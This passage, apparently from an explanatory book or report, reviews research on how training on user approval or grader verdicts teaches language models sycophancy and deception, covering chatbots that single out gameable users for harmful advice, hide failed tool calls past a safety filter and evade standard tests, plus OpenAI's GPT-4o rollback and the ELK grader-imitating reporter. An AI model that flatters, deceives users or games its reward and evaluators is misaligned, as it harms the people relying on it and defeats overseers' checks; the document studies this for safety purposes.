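$$4.31\,p>5.37\,(1-p), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>0.55$$

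If 2% of users are gameable and the chatbot knows nothing about the person it is talking to, harmful advice earns much less reward on average than harmless advice. It earns more only when something about the user raises the probability that they are gameable from 2% to 55%. A cue can do that if it is about 61 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The memory notes were that informative because the researchers had written them to separate the two kinds of user.

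The chatbot from the 2% run earned 6.50 from gameable users and 7.14 from the others, and it did better than the original model with both groups. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would see an improvement.

In follow-up runs where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues weakened or changed the cue that identified them. In one run, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility, possibly because the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful and less likely to try harmful replies. Other runs had no notes, and the users' opening messages differed only subtly or not at all. The chatbot then used the second turn to work out whom it was talking to, but not reliably. It was harmful in 75% of conversations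 with gameable users and in 20% of those with users who wouldn't reward harm.

Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris without Paris filling 5% of its training text. A popular chatbot would collect plenty of such conversations even if only a tiny minority of its users were gameable. But the smaller that minority is, the more clearly a cue has to distinguish gameable users from others. By the arithmetic above, if one user in a thousand is gameable, the cue has to be over 1,200 times as common among them as among other users. A long conversation history might be that revealing for some people, but nobody has measured how many.

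### Standard tests and attempted repairs

Published tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to expose the trained chatbots, though the researchers had expected them to. One test measures how far a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user hints at an answer. The original model scored 0.14, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored 0.13. On a sentence-completion test, the original had a 12% probability of producing at least one toxic completion in 25 tries, compared with 10% for the targeting chatbot. Even the chatbot trained entirely on gameable therapy users reached only 0.21 and 18%. The booking chatbot, which lied about reservations, matched the original on both tests.

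The targeting chatbot passes because nothing in the test questions suggests a gameable user. When a reader of the researchers' online summary asked what would happen if the tests included such a cue, one of the researchers guessed that the scores would get much worse and said the check would take few resources. But a developer would have to know which cue to include, and after training on real users, it could be anything that happens to correlate with generous ratings.

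Williams and colleagues tried two repairs. The first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using public collections of human judgements about harmless answers. This barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. But the chatbot's sycophancy score on the quiz questions fell to 0.06 and its toxicity to 4%, both well below the original model's, so the harmful chatbot looked safer on these tests than the harmless model it started from.

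The second fix used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations it judged harmful before they could count as thumbs-ups. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles, one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. No version was clearly best. Filtering often reduced the harm, but it failed in two ways.

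In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming false success, but the chatbot learned to discourage the booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. After the tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the error. The filter let such replies through, even though its input included the failed tool call and its instructions listed hidden errors as an example of deception. Users would also find this deception harder to detect than a false confirmation, which they would discover when they arrived at the restaurant.

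In therapy talk and political questions, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot became harmful anyway. By late in training, the filter was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. Among the conversations that passed, the slightly more indulgent ones still had better ratings, and Williams and colleagues think the chatbot extrapolated from these small differences to much worse behaviour. If they are right, a developer who removed every harmful example would still have to make sure that the more indulgent replies among the harmless examples don't consistently get better ratings. The filter could still block harmful replies after training, before users see them, at least where the harm is as obvious as it was in these two settings.

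### What the chatbots wrote in their notes

The previous section distinguished a system that wants reward from one with habits that earn it. To look for motives, Williams and colleagues gave a trained therapy chatbot a private scratchpad and told it to keep asking itself why it was pursuing its goals. It almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. In one test, according to the note on the user, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him. The chatbot wrote that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right" and recommended the drug. In rare cases, it wrote openly about exploiting a user's weaknesses.

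The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding reasons for what one already wants to do. Their training never used a scratchpad, so it hadn't directly rewarded these justifications. The notes look more like excuses for a habit than a plan to collect ratings. But they are weak evidence, because the reasoning a model writes may not be what produced its answer, and because the researchers pressed the chatbot for deep motives after milder prompts had produced only shallow ones.

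### What simulated users can and cannot show

The simulation is good evidence that training can find a deceptive policy, a claim that earlier sections separated from the claim that such a policy would score highest. The second claim was true here by design, because the researchers set up the ratings so that harmful replies would score well. A safety-trained model then found those replies by random trial within a few rounds, which the researchers had not built in and did not expect.

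The simulation can't show how often real people would reward such replies. A prompt told the simulated users how to judge, the booking tool failed every time, and skipping medicine always felt good. Ratings were also much more frequent than real feedback. The researchers first wanted the user model to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but it was very bad at following instructions to do so only occasionally. Instead, they had every reply rated and used the highest and lowest, assuming that these resemble the replies real users would mark.

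Another problem is that Llama graded another copy of Llama in three settings, so the chatbot may have learned to exploit quirks in Llama's ratings that people don't share. The Gemma runs show that the result doesn't depend on which model is being trained, but they don't test whether the ratings match people's.

Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users who resemble the gameable ones. Some people probably do reward validation of a bad idea, or rate a booking before learning that it failed. But the 2% result also depends on the chatbot being able to recognise such users. They didn't test their method on real people because repeated deployment would have been costly and, given the topics, possibly unethical. Companies do have feedback from real users, and some have trained models on it.

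### Losing track of the truth

The booking chatbot might have made false statements because it had lost track of what happened, or because its statements no longer depended on the information it had. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Machine Bullshit*, which uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth.

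The researchers simulated a shop where a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The customer can see the prices but has to ask about everything else. For the cheapest product, the researchers varied what the chatbot knew about the feature the customer wanted. In a third of 3,600 scenarios the product had the feature, in a third it lacked it, and in a third the information was missing. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after training it with RLHF on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation.

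The chatbot largely learned to claim that the product had the feature, whether or not this was true. The share of replies making this claim rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the product lacked the feature, from 20.9% to 84.5% when the information was missing, and from 87.5% to 97.8% when the product did have the feature.

Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF increases deception more when the truth is unknown, but that depends on how one measures the increase. Deceptive claims rose by 63.6 percentage points when the truth was unknown and by 56.1 points when the product was known to lack the feature. But they became about four times as common in the first case and almost six times as common in the second.

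To estimate what the chatbot believed, they asked it multiple-choice questions about the product and recorded the probability $p$ it gave to the feature being present. They then compared $p$ with what it told the customer, $y$, which is 1 for a claim that the feature is present and 0 for a claim that it is absent. Their "Bullshit Index" is

$$\text{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. An honest chatbot has an index near 0. So does a consistent liar, whose statements are the reverse of its beliefs but still depend on them. An index near 1 means the statements have little to do with the beliefs.

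After RLHF, the association between the chatbot's claims and the product information fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The researchers attribute most of this drop to the chatbot no longer reporting what it believed, rather than to confusion about the products. They measured belief by the probability the chatbot gave to a multiple-choice answer, which is only a rough measure, but the chatbot had been given the correct information whenever the product lacked the feature.

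This experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's abstract, which attributes the problem to RLHF in general. The ratings came from customers who hadn't yet received the product and couldn't check what they had been told. RLHF with better-informed graders might well have a different effect.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer to a rival's. In the main results, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Deception rose even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so the last figure could reflect a low starting rate, and the audiences were again language models. Still,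 the experiment suggests that the problem isn't confined to chatbots that serve one customer at a time.

### Asking for the rating later

If customers reward false claims because they rate too early, a developer could ask for ratings later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the same kind of shop, using a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The customer first decides what to buy. Another language model then simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the 8K resolution the customer wanted. The customer gives a rating only after this simulation.

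Let $s$ stand for the facts about the products, $a$ for what the customer does after reading the answer, and $U(s,a)$ for how well that choice serves them. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback estimate

$$\text{immediate: }\sum_s b(s\mid\text{answer})\,U(s,a)\qquad\qquad\text{hindsight: }\sum_s P(s)\,U(s,a)$$

Here $b$ is what the customer believes after reading the answer, and $P$ comes from a model of the world that doesn't take the conversation as input. With immediate feedback, the chatbot can raise the estimate by making $b$ too optimistic, but with hindsight its answer can change the estimate only by changing what the customer does. Even an inaccurate $P$ doesn't restore the incentive to mislead, because nothing the chatbot says affects the errors in $P$.

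The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,000 comparisons for each kind of task. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer and the outcomes. The researchers scored the customer's real benefit separately from the customer's rating. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a product with the feature scored the lowest available price for such a product divided by the price paid, so paying more than necessary scored less than 1.

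With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real benefit fell, eventually so far below zero that customers would have done better on average by leaving the shop. With hindsight, both rose and the benefit ended above zero. When a customer asked for an 8K television and none was available, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the three models qualified, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. Liang and colleagues found similar patterns in restaurant recommendations and course advice. In their online study with real people, hindsight training improved both the participants' choices and their satisfaction.

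The effect extended to other subjects, although both chatbots had trained only on shopping. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and on two other test collections covering problems such as invented facts and sycophancy, the hindsight-trained chatbot did better than the one trained on immediate ratings. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse than the original model.

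Whether delaying feedback removes the incentive to deceive depends on what customers learn in the meantime. In the satisfaction-button calculation, a confident falsehood stopped being advantageous once users caught about 44% of such falsehoods before pressing the button. Customers learn a television's resolution when they unpack it, so they catch close to 100% of false claims about it, and the incentive disappears.

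Other falsehoods go undetected even after the product arrives. A customer who learns only that the new television works as promised may never find out that a cheaper one would have done just as well. Liang and colleagues also tested an "oracle" version of hindsight that gives the customer full information, which real shoppers don't have. Since the customer in these experiments rates the outcome together with the earlier conversation, flattery could still raise the score.

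A short delay in feedback can even make matters worse. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the transplant patient rated the chatbot after following its advice and enjoying a day without pills, but before organ rejection would have set in, so the delayed feedback rewarded the manipulation. Delay therefore removes the incentive to deceive users about claims they will have checked by the time they give a rating. For other claims, it weakens the incentive or leaves it unchanged.

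In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a small language model act as a customer-service agent by day and trained it each night on the conversations that seemed to have satisfied the simulated customers. A separate program judged satisfaction from the customers' words, usually correctly. But the customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the agent had made the right change, so they often thanked it when it had failed. About 80% of the conversations selected for training were failed tasks. Over 30 days, the larger of the two models tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from completing 23% of its exam tasks to 4%. Training on the true outcomes also lowered the score, to 13%, and with only three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, where the model ended at 2% when trained on satisfaction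 and 35% when trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp measured completed tasks, not what the agent told customers, so the study can't show that the agent learned to lie, although the training would have rewarded a lie that earned a customer's thanks.

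## Thumbs-up data in ChatGPT and in Meta's chatbots

The chatbots in these experiments learned from simulated users, but OpenAI and Meta have used signals from real users. Both have described the problems they had.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation. On Monday, they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

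The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of the user and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on many signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and the weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The company believes the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It also reports that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

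A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while thumbs data scores the flattering one two points higher. If thumbs data gets 20% of the weight, the honest answer still leads by $0.8\times1-0.2\times2=0.4$. Suppose a different change cuts the primary signal's margin from 1 point to 0.4. Without thumbs data, the honest answer still leads by 0.4. With both changes, its lead becomes $0.8\times0.4-0.2\times2=-0.08$, so training favours the flattering answer.

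OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version and seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk with each model before launch said that this one "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

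OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model that has learned to collect thumbs-ups should do well in them. Averages can also hide harm to a few people, as they did with the chatbot that learned to single out the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harm in Williams and colleagues' study.

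OpenAI knows first-hand what it changed, what its tests showed and why it released the update, but it is inferring the cause of the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part", with user feedback "likely amplifying" the shift. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so OpenAI can't tell from it which of them was responsible. Its account reports no experiment in which it removed only the thumbs signal and trained the model again. OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

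OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from earlier the same week, put more of the blame on user feedback. It said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Like the delayed ratings in the shopping experiments, this would help only with faults that users discover before OpenAI measures their satisfaction. A user whom ChatGPT has encouraged to quarrel with a friend, for example, may stay satisfied for years.

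Most of OpenAI's other fixes concerned how it decides whether to release a model. It committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and promised to give more weight to testers' impressions. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which it still called "often useful" because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

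### Why Meta stopped short of training directly on user signals

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, which they built on Llama 3.1. They aimed to increase engagement and measured it in week-long A/B tests. They tracked its breadth by how regularly users engaged during the week, and its depth by how much users engaged if they did so at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both.

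The main reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences between replies. The researchers also built models that predict what a user will do after a reply, such as give it a thumbs-up, react with a heart or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions for thumbs-ups and continued conversations correlated highly with the annotator-based reward. Nie and colleagues nevertheless concluded that such user-signal models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

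- *Delayed feedback*: Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer at the end. The model that predicts thumbs-ups therefore prefers long answers to clarifying questions. If the user asks about a sleep supplement, "Do you take any other medicines?" may be the most useful reply and still score badly.
- *Ending bias*: Users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The prediction model learns to associate such pleasantries with approval. The researchers say that this reproduced the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.
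- *Uneven ratios*: The proportion of positive to negative reactions varies greatly with the purpose of the chat, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A prediction model can do well by recognising the kind of chat without judging the reply.
- *Confounding context*: A user who was already happy three messages ago is likely to react well to the next reply too. The prediction model gives too much weight to this earlier mood and too little to the reply it is supposed to score.

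These biases differ from the problem with the satisfaction button, where users reward false answers because they believe them. They could arise even if every user were well informed and pressed the button only for good answers, because the error is in working out why the user pressed it. The ending bias, for instance, can teach a chatbot to flatter people who don't particularly enjoy flattery. It is therefore uncertain whether Meta's explanation also fits ChatGPT, where OpenAI pointed to users sometimes favouring more agreeable answers.

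The researchers were also cautious because version 12 had failed. The annotator-based reward model usually scored a new version's replies above the old version's in 50% to 65% of comparisons. For version 12, this preference rate jumped to 70.7% on conversations from real users but fell to 43.7% on internal conversations. When Meta released version 12, breadth hardly changed (up 0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the chatbot to give kinds of replies that the reward model scored unreliably. They now treat a large gap between the two rates as a warning and try to keep the preference rate below 65%, ideally around 60%.

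The next three versions stayed within that limit and engagement rose again, but the limit is only a rule of thumb because it is based on one clear failure in eight releases. Version 12 is also weak evidence against thumbs data in particular. Nie and colleagues cite it as a reason to restrict user signals, but they attribute the failure to over-optimising the reward model and don't specify what part predicted thumbs-ups played.

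Meta now uses these signals only in a step called rejection sampling. For each prompt, a model writes several candidate replies, a reward model ranks them, and the best one becomes a training example if it scores high enough. The predictions for thumbs-ups and continued conversations contribute to this ranking. Selecting from existing candidates limits how much one round can change the model. If 1% of candidate replies are flattering and the ranking always puts flattery first, choosing the best of ten raises the flattering share to about 10%. Reinforcement learning would keep raising that share as long as flattery scored better, with only the penalty for drift to limit it. But Meta repeats the selection with every new version, so a bias could still build up over several rounds.

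Correcting the reward may not be enough either. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so that using emojis could no longer directly raise the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which they attribute to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages. Flattery in past conversations might spread the same way, though they didn't test this.

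Meta's experience is little evidence of whether its chatbots became more honest. The goal throughout was engagement, and the reply measures that Nie and colleagues list as most important include emoji use, preachiness and needless refusals, but not sycophancy. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions, which they count as an improvement. It may be one for a companion character, but a user with a bad plan might be better off with a less cheerful reply.

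### How people rate sycophantic answers

OpenAI's explanation depends on the assumption that real users tend to reward agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). In the first, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum users. In the second, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

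Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment when they published the work in *Science* under the same title. They repeated the imagined disputes but told some participants that a human had written the reply. The table gives the estimated difference in points between participants who got sycophantic replies and those who got critical ones. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

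| What participants rated | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, AI or human author (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
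| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies roughly 9% to 15% higher for quality, and those replies made them surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Participants thought less of a reply when they believed an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

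Training can amplify even a 9% advantage in ratings. Suppose this advantage meant that 54.5% of users gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up, compared with 50% for a critical one, and that the system started out flattering 10% of the time. The best policy would flatter about 15% of the time with the drift penalty $\beta$ at 0.1, and about half the time with $\beta$ at 0.02. Nobody in these studies pressed a thumbs-up button, so the conversion from ratings to presses is a guess.

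The experiments also compared agreement with outright disapproval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from people rating a chatbot lower because it condemned them. For the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right, which would make the supportive reply accurate.

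*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four chatbots: objective, baseline, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic. Participants rated the objective chatbot lower on respect than each of the others, averaging 3.66 against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. So people may penalise a chatbot for being blunt, whether or not they want flattery. The distinction makes little difference for training, because a policy gains from agreeing with users either way. The study gives less support to the idea that sycophancy keeps people talking, since participants averaged 3.28 exchanges per discussion with the strongly sycophantic chatbot and 3.57 with the objective one.

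Some people do react against flattery. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), one participant compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously, and several others made similar comments. Thirteen participants appreciated it when the chatbot acknowledged their view and then challenged it. But others took its agreement as real support for their ideas, especially when its tone was neutral. Open flattery may therefore reduce users' approval of a chatbot, while agreement that sounds impartial is harder to discount. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues called the sycophantic AI "objective" and "fair". In the 2025 experiments, those who had talked to it mentioned objectivity about as often as those who had talked to the critical AI.

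People can nevertheless recognise sycophancy when someone asks them about it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire in which users rate chatbots on traits such as uncritical agreement and obsequiousness. In an experiment in the paper, the average ratings of highly sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large gap. A developer could therefore learn more by asking users whether an answer was too agreeable than by asking whether they liked it. Warning users about sycophancy seems to help less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it swayed them.

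Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 models took the user's side. On 2,000 posts where the Reddit forum had found the writer at fault, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. When users described lying, forging a signature or other harmful acts, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear position. *Science* published these figures in March 2026, but the researchers collected them between March and August 2025 from models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so they don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 would behave. They also don't show that thumbs-up data caused the sycophancy, since paid graders sometimes prefer sycophantic answers too.

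### What user feedback adds

A developer might respond to these possible risks by replacing thumbs data with grades from another AI. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that this would lose information that AI graders lack.

The researchers took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly in programming and mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each, for example by swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. They then asked Gemini to improve the damaged answers, either with or without a simulated user's comment on how to fix them. It repaired 86.3% without the comment and 95.6% with it. The researchers repeated the test with comments that real users had made in 1,000 conversations. The comments raised Gemini's repair rate from 70% to 89%, and raised the rate for Qwen3-8B, a much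 smaller model, from 26% to 53%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the two versions in cases where only the one with feedback had fixed the problem. It chose Gemini 3 Flash's corrected answer only 54.6% of the time on the planted errors and 34% of the time on the real conversations. AI graders had the most trouble with errors that a model couldn't repair without help, and they tended to favour improvements in style. A developer who relied on such a grader might wrongly conclude that user feedback was useless, because the grader missed what the feedback had fixed.

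The evidence from planted errors is stronger because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. For the real conversations, an AI judged whether the new answer had dealt with the user's complaint, and its judgments agreed only weakly with those of human checkers. The measure is also biased towards the version that had seen the complaint. More than half of the real comments didn't concern a general fault. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan, which doesn't mean the first recipe was wrong.

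A written correction also carries far more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. When the simulated user said only that the answer was wrong, roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, the repair rate rose by 3.4 percentage points for the larger model and 10.3 points for the smaller one. The models used the feedback to revise a single answer and weren't trained on it, though Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training.

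Their results support collecting complaints more than rewarding approval. A complaint can direct a developer to a fault that other graders missed, and someone can then check whether the fault is real, while a thumbs-up doesn't identify anything to check. But users can't complain about an error that the answer hides from them, so a developer shouldn't assume that an answer without complaints is good.

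## Answers that people grade for accuracy

Developers who don't want to reward approval can pay people to judge whether answers are true. For the supplement question, a grader might have ten minutes, a search engine and instructions to ignore the tone. The grader hasn't bought the pills and has no reason to mind that the evidence is weak, so flattery should earn less reward. But the reward still depends on what the grader concludes, so the AI will be rewarded for inventing trials if they convince the grader.

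### The guarded vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the room through a camera, but they can't follow most of what the machinery does. The AI predicts what the camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video looks just as good.

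To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the AI has to take the tampering into account somewhere in its calculation. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering. The developer therefore adds a *reporter*, a part of the system that can draw on this calculation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The developer trains the reporter on situations that people can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy. The developer hopes the reporter will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI is in charge.

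Two very different policies would do well in this training:

- The *honest reporter* translates what the AI's calculation implies about the diamond into human terms.
- The *grader-imitating reporter* works out what a person who watched the video would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

If a thief puts a crooked picture of the diamond in front of the camera, both reporters answer that the diamond is gone. If the picture is perfect, the honest reporter still gives that answer, but the grader-imitating reporter answers that the diamond is safe. Training that includes only crooked pictures therefore can't distinguish the two reporters. This resembles the earlier example of a human who sees only an installation log, except that here the developer can ask the AI what happened.

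### A thousand graded questions

Suppose the developer trains on 1,000 questions, of which the grader misjudges 30, and gives one point for each answer that matches the grader's verdict. The honest reporter misses a point on each misjudged question and scores 970. The grader-imitating reporter scores 1,000, so training favours it even though the grader is right 97% of the time. If the grader misjudged only 10 questions, the honest reporter would score 990, still below the imitator's 1,000.

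A policy can earn the full 1,000 points only if it can predict all 30 mistakes. If 10 of them are slips, such as clicking the wrong box, no policy can predict those 10, and the grader-imitating reporter averages about 990. If all 30 are slips, the reporter has no advantage. The harmful mistakes are the systematic ones, such as trusting any answer that cites a journal.

A policy can also benefit from imitating the grader only in part. One that answers honestly but invents a journal reference when it is unsure might gain 12 of the 30 points and score 982. Training may produce that habit much more easily than a complete model of how the grader thinks.

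Christiano and colleagues discuss the grader's mistakes mostly in an appendix, because they worry about a harder case in which the grader makes none. Both reporters then score 1,000, so the reward doesn't favor the honest one. Christiano and colleagues note that other writers saw the grader's mistakes as the main obstacle, and that Yudkowsky expected mistakes to cause problems for sufficiently powerful AI, but they thought developers had several promising ways to remove or tolerate them.

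### How the honest reporter could win anyway

Training doesn't select policies by score alone. It reaches some kinds of solution more easily than others, and developers can add penalties of their own, for example for complexity or computing time. Let $e$ be the share of questions on which the grader is predictably wrong, $C$ the amount of whatever the penalty counts, and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. The honest reporter comes out ahead if

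$$e+\lambda C_{\text{honest}}<\lambda C_{\text{imitating}},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda\,(C_{\text{imitating}}-C_{\text{honest}})>e$$

With 30 mistakes in 1,000 questions, $e$ is 0.03. The developer can try to make imitation more costly or to make $e$ smaller.

A penalty for complexity could favour the grader-imitating reporter over the honest one. There is some reason to expect the imitator to be more complex, since it needs a model of how people draw conclusions from a video, while the honest reporter only needs to translate what the AI has already worked out. But that translation could be harder than the imitation. If the AI predicts the video by tracking atoms, finding the atoms that make up a diamond or a person might be more complicated than imitating someone who watches the screen. A penalty for computing time could fail in a similar way.

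Developers could also compare a reporter's answers about two almost identical sequences of actions, where the tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only where people can see it would look suspicious. Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could learn to keep its stories consistent, although they think this might require so much computation that answering honestly would be easier. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later idea, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by choosing at random among the explanations that fit the video.

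These are counterexamples to methods meant to work in every case. They show that a method could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano put the chance that some method works in every case at perhaps 50%.

To make $e$ smaller, the developer can deduct points only when the grader is confident that another answer is clearly better. If the grader admits to being unsure about 25 of the 30 misjudged questions, the honest reporter loses only 5 points and $e$ falls to 0.005. This may still be too high. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if training needs only 10,000 examples to find the honest reporter, it can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The original rate of 30 in 1,000 is 300 times that limit. They thought graders could find enough questions on which to be almost certain, even if the tolerable rate were one in a billion. This is easier to believe for questions about whether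 a diamond is in a room than for questions about whether a supplement improves sleep.

Training could also produce the honest reporter because it never finds the one that predicts what a person would say. This is hard to count on with a language model, which has learned from human text and so starts out with a good deal of information about what people would say and accept. Christiano and colleagues warn that as such models improve, it will become less clear whether they are reporting what they have worked out or only predicting what a person would say.

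### What graders preferred in 2023

Real graders make predictable mistakes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied this with models from 2023, which developers have since replaced. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. A single feature changed the chance that people would prefer an answer by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though people also favoured truthful answers.

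The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and prepared three replies to each: a sycophantic one that argued persuasively for the misconception, a bare correction such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", and a correction with an explanation. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

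The 45% is the more worrying figure. The reward model may have penalised a bare correction as unhelpful because it gave no reasons. When both replies gave reasons, the comparison more closely tested whether the reward model could tell good reasons from bad ones.

Crowdworkers made the same comparison between the sycophantic replies and the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes probably didn't come from wanting their own opinions confirmed. However, the sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts.

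In another test, Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each misconception and had a grader pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A grader that always picked a truthful reply when there was one would have picked a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time. So in about half the cases, the reward model picked a sycophantic reply even though a truthful one was available. Selecting with this reward model still made the replies less sycophantic than they were without selection.

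### Training a model against hurried graders

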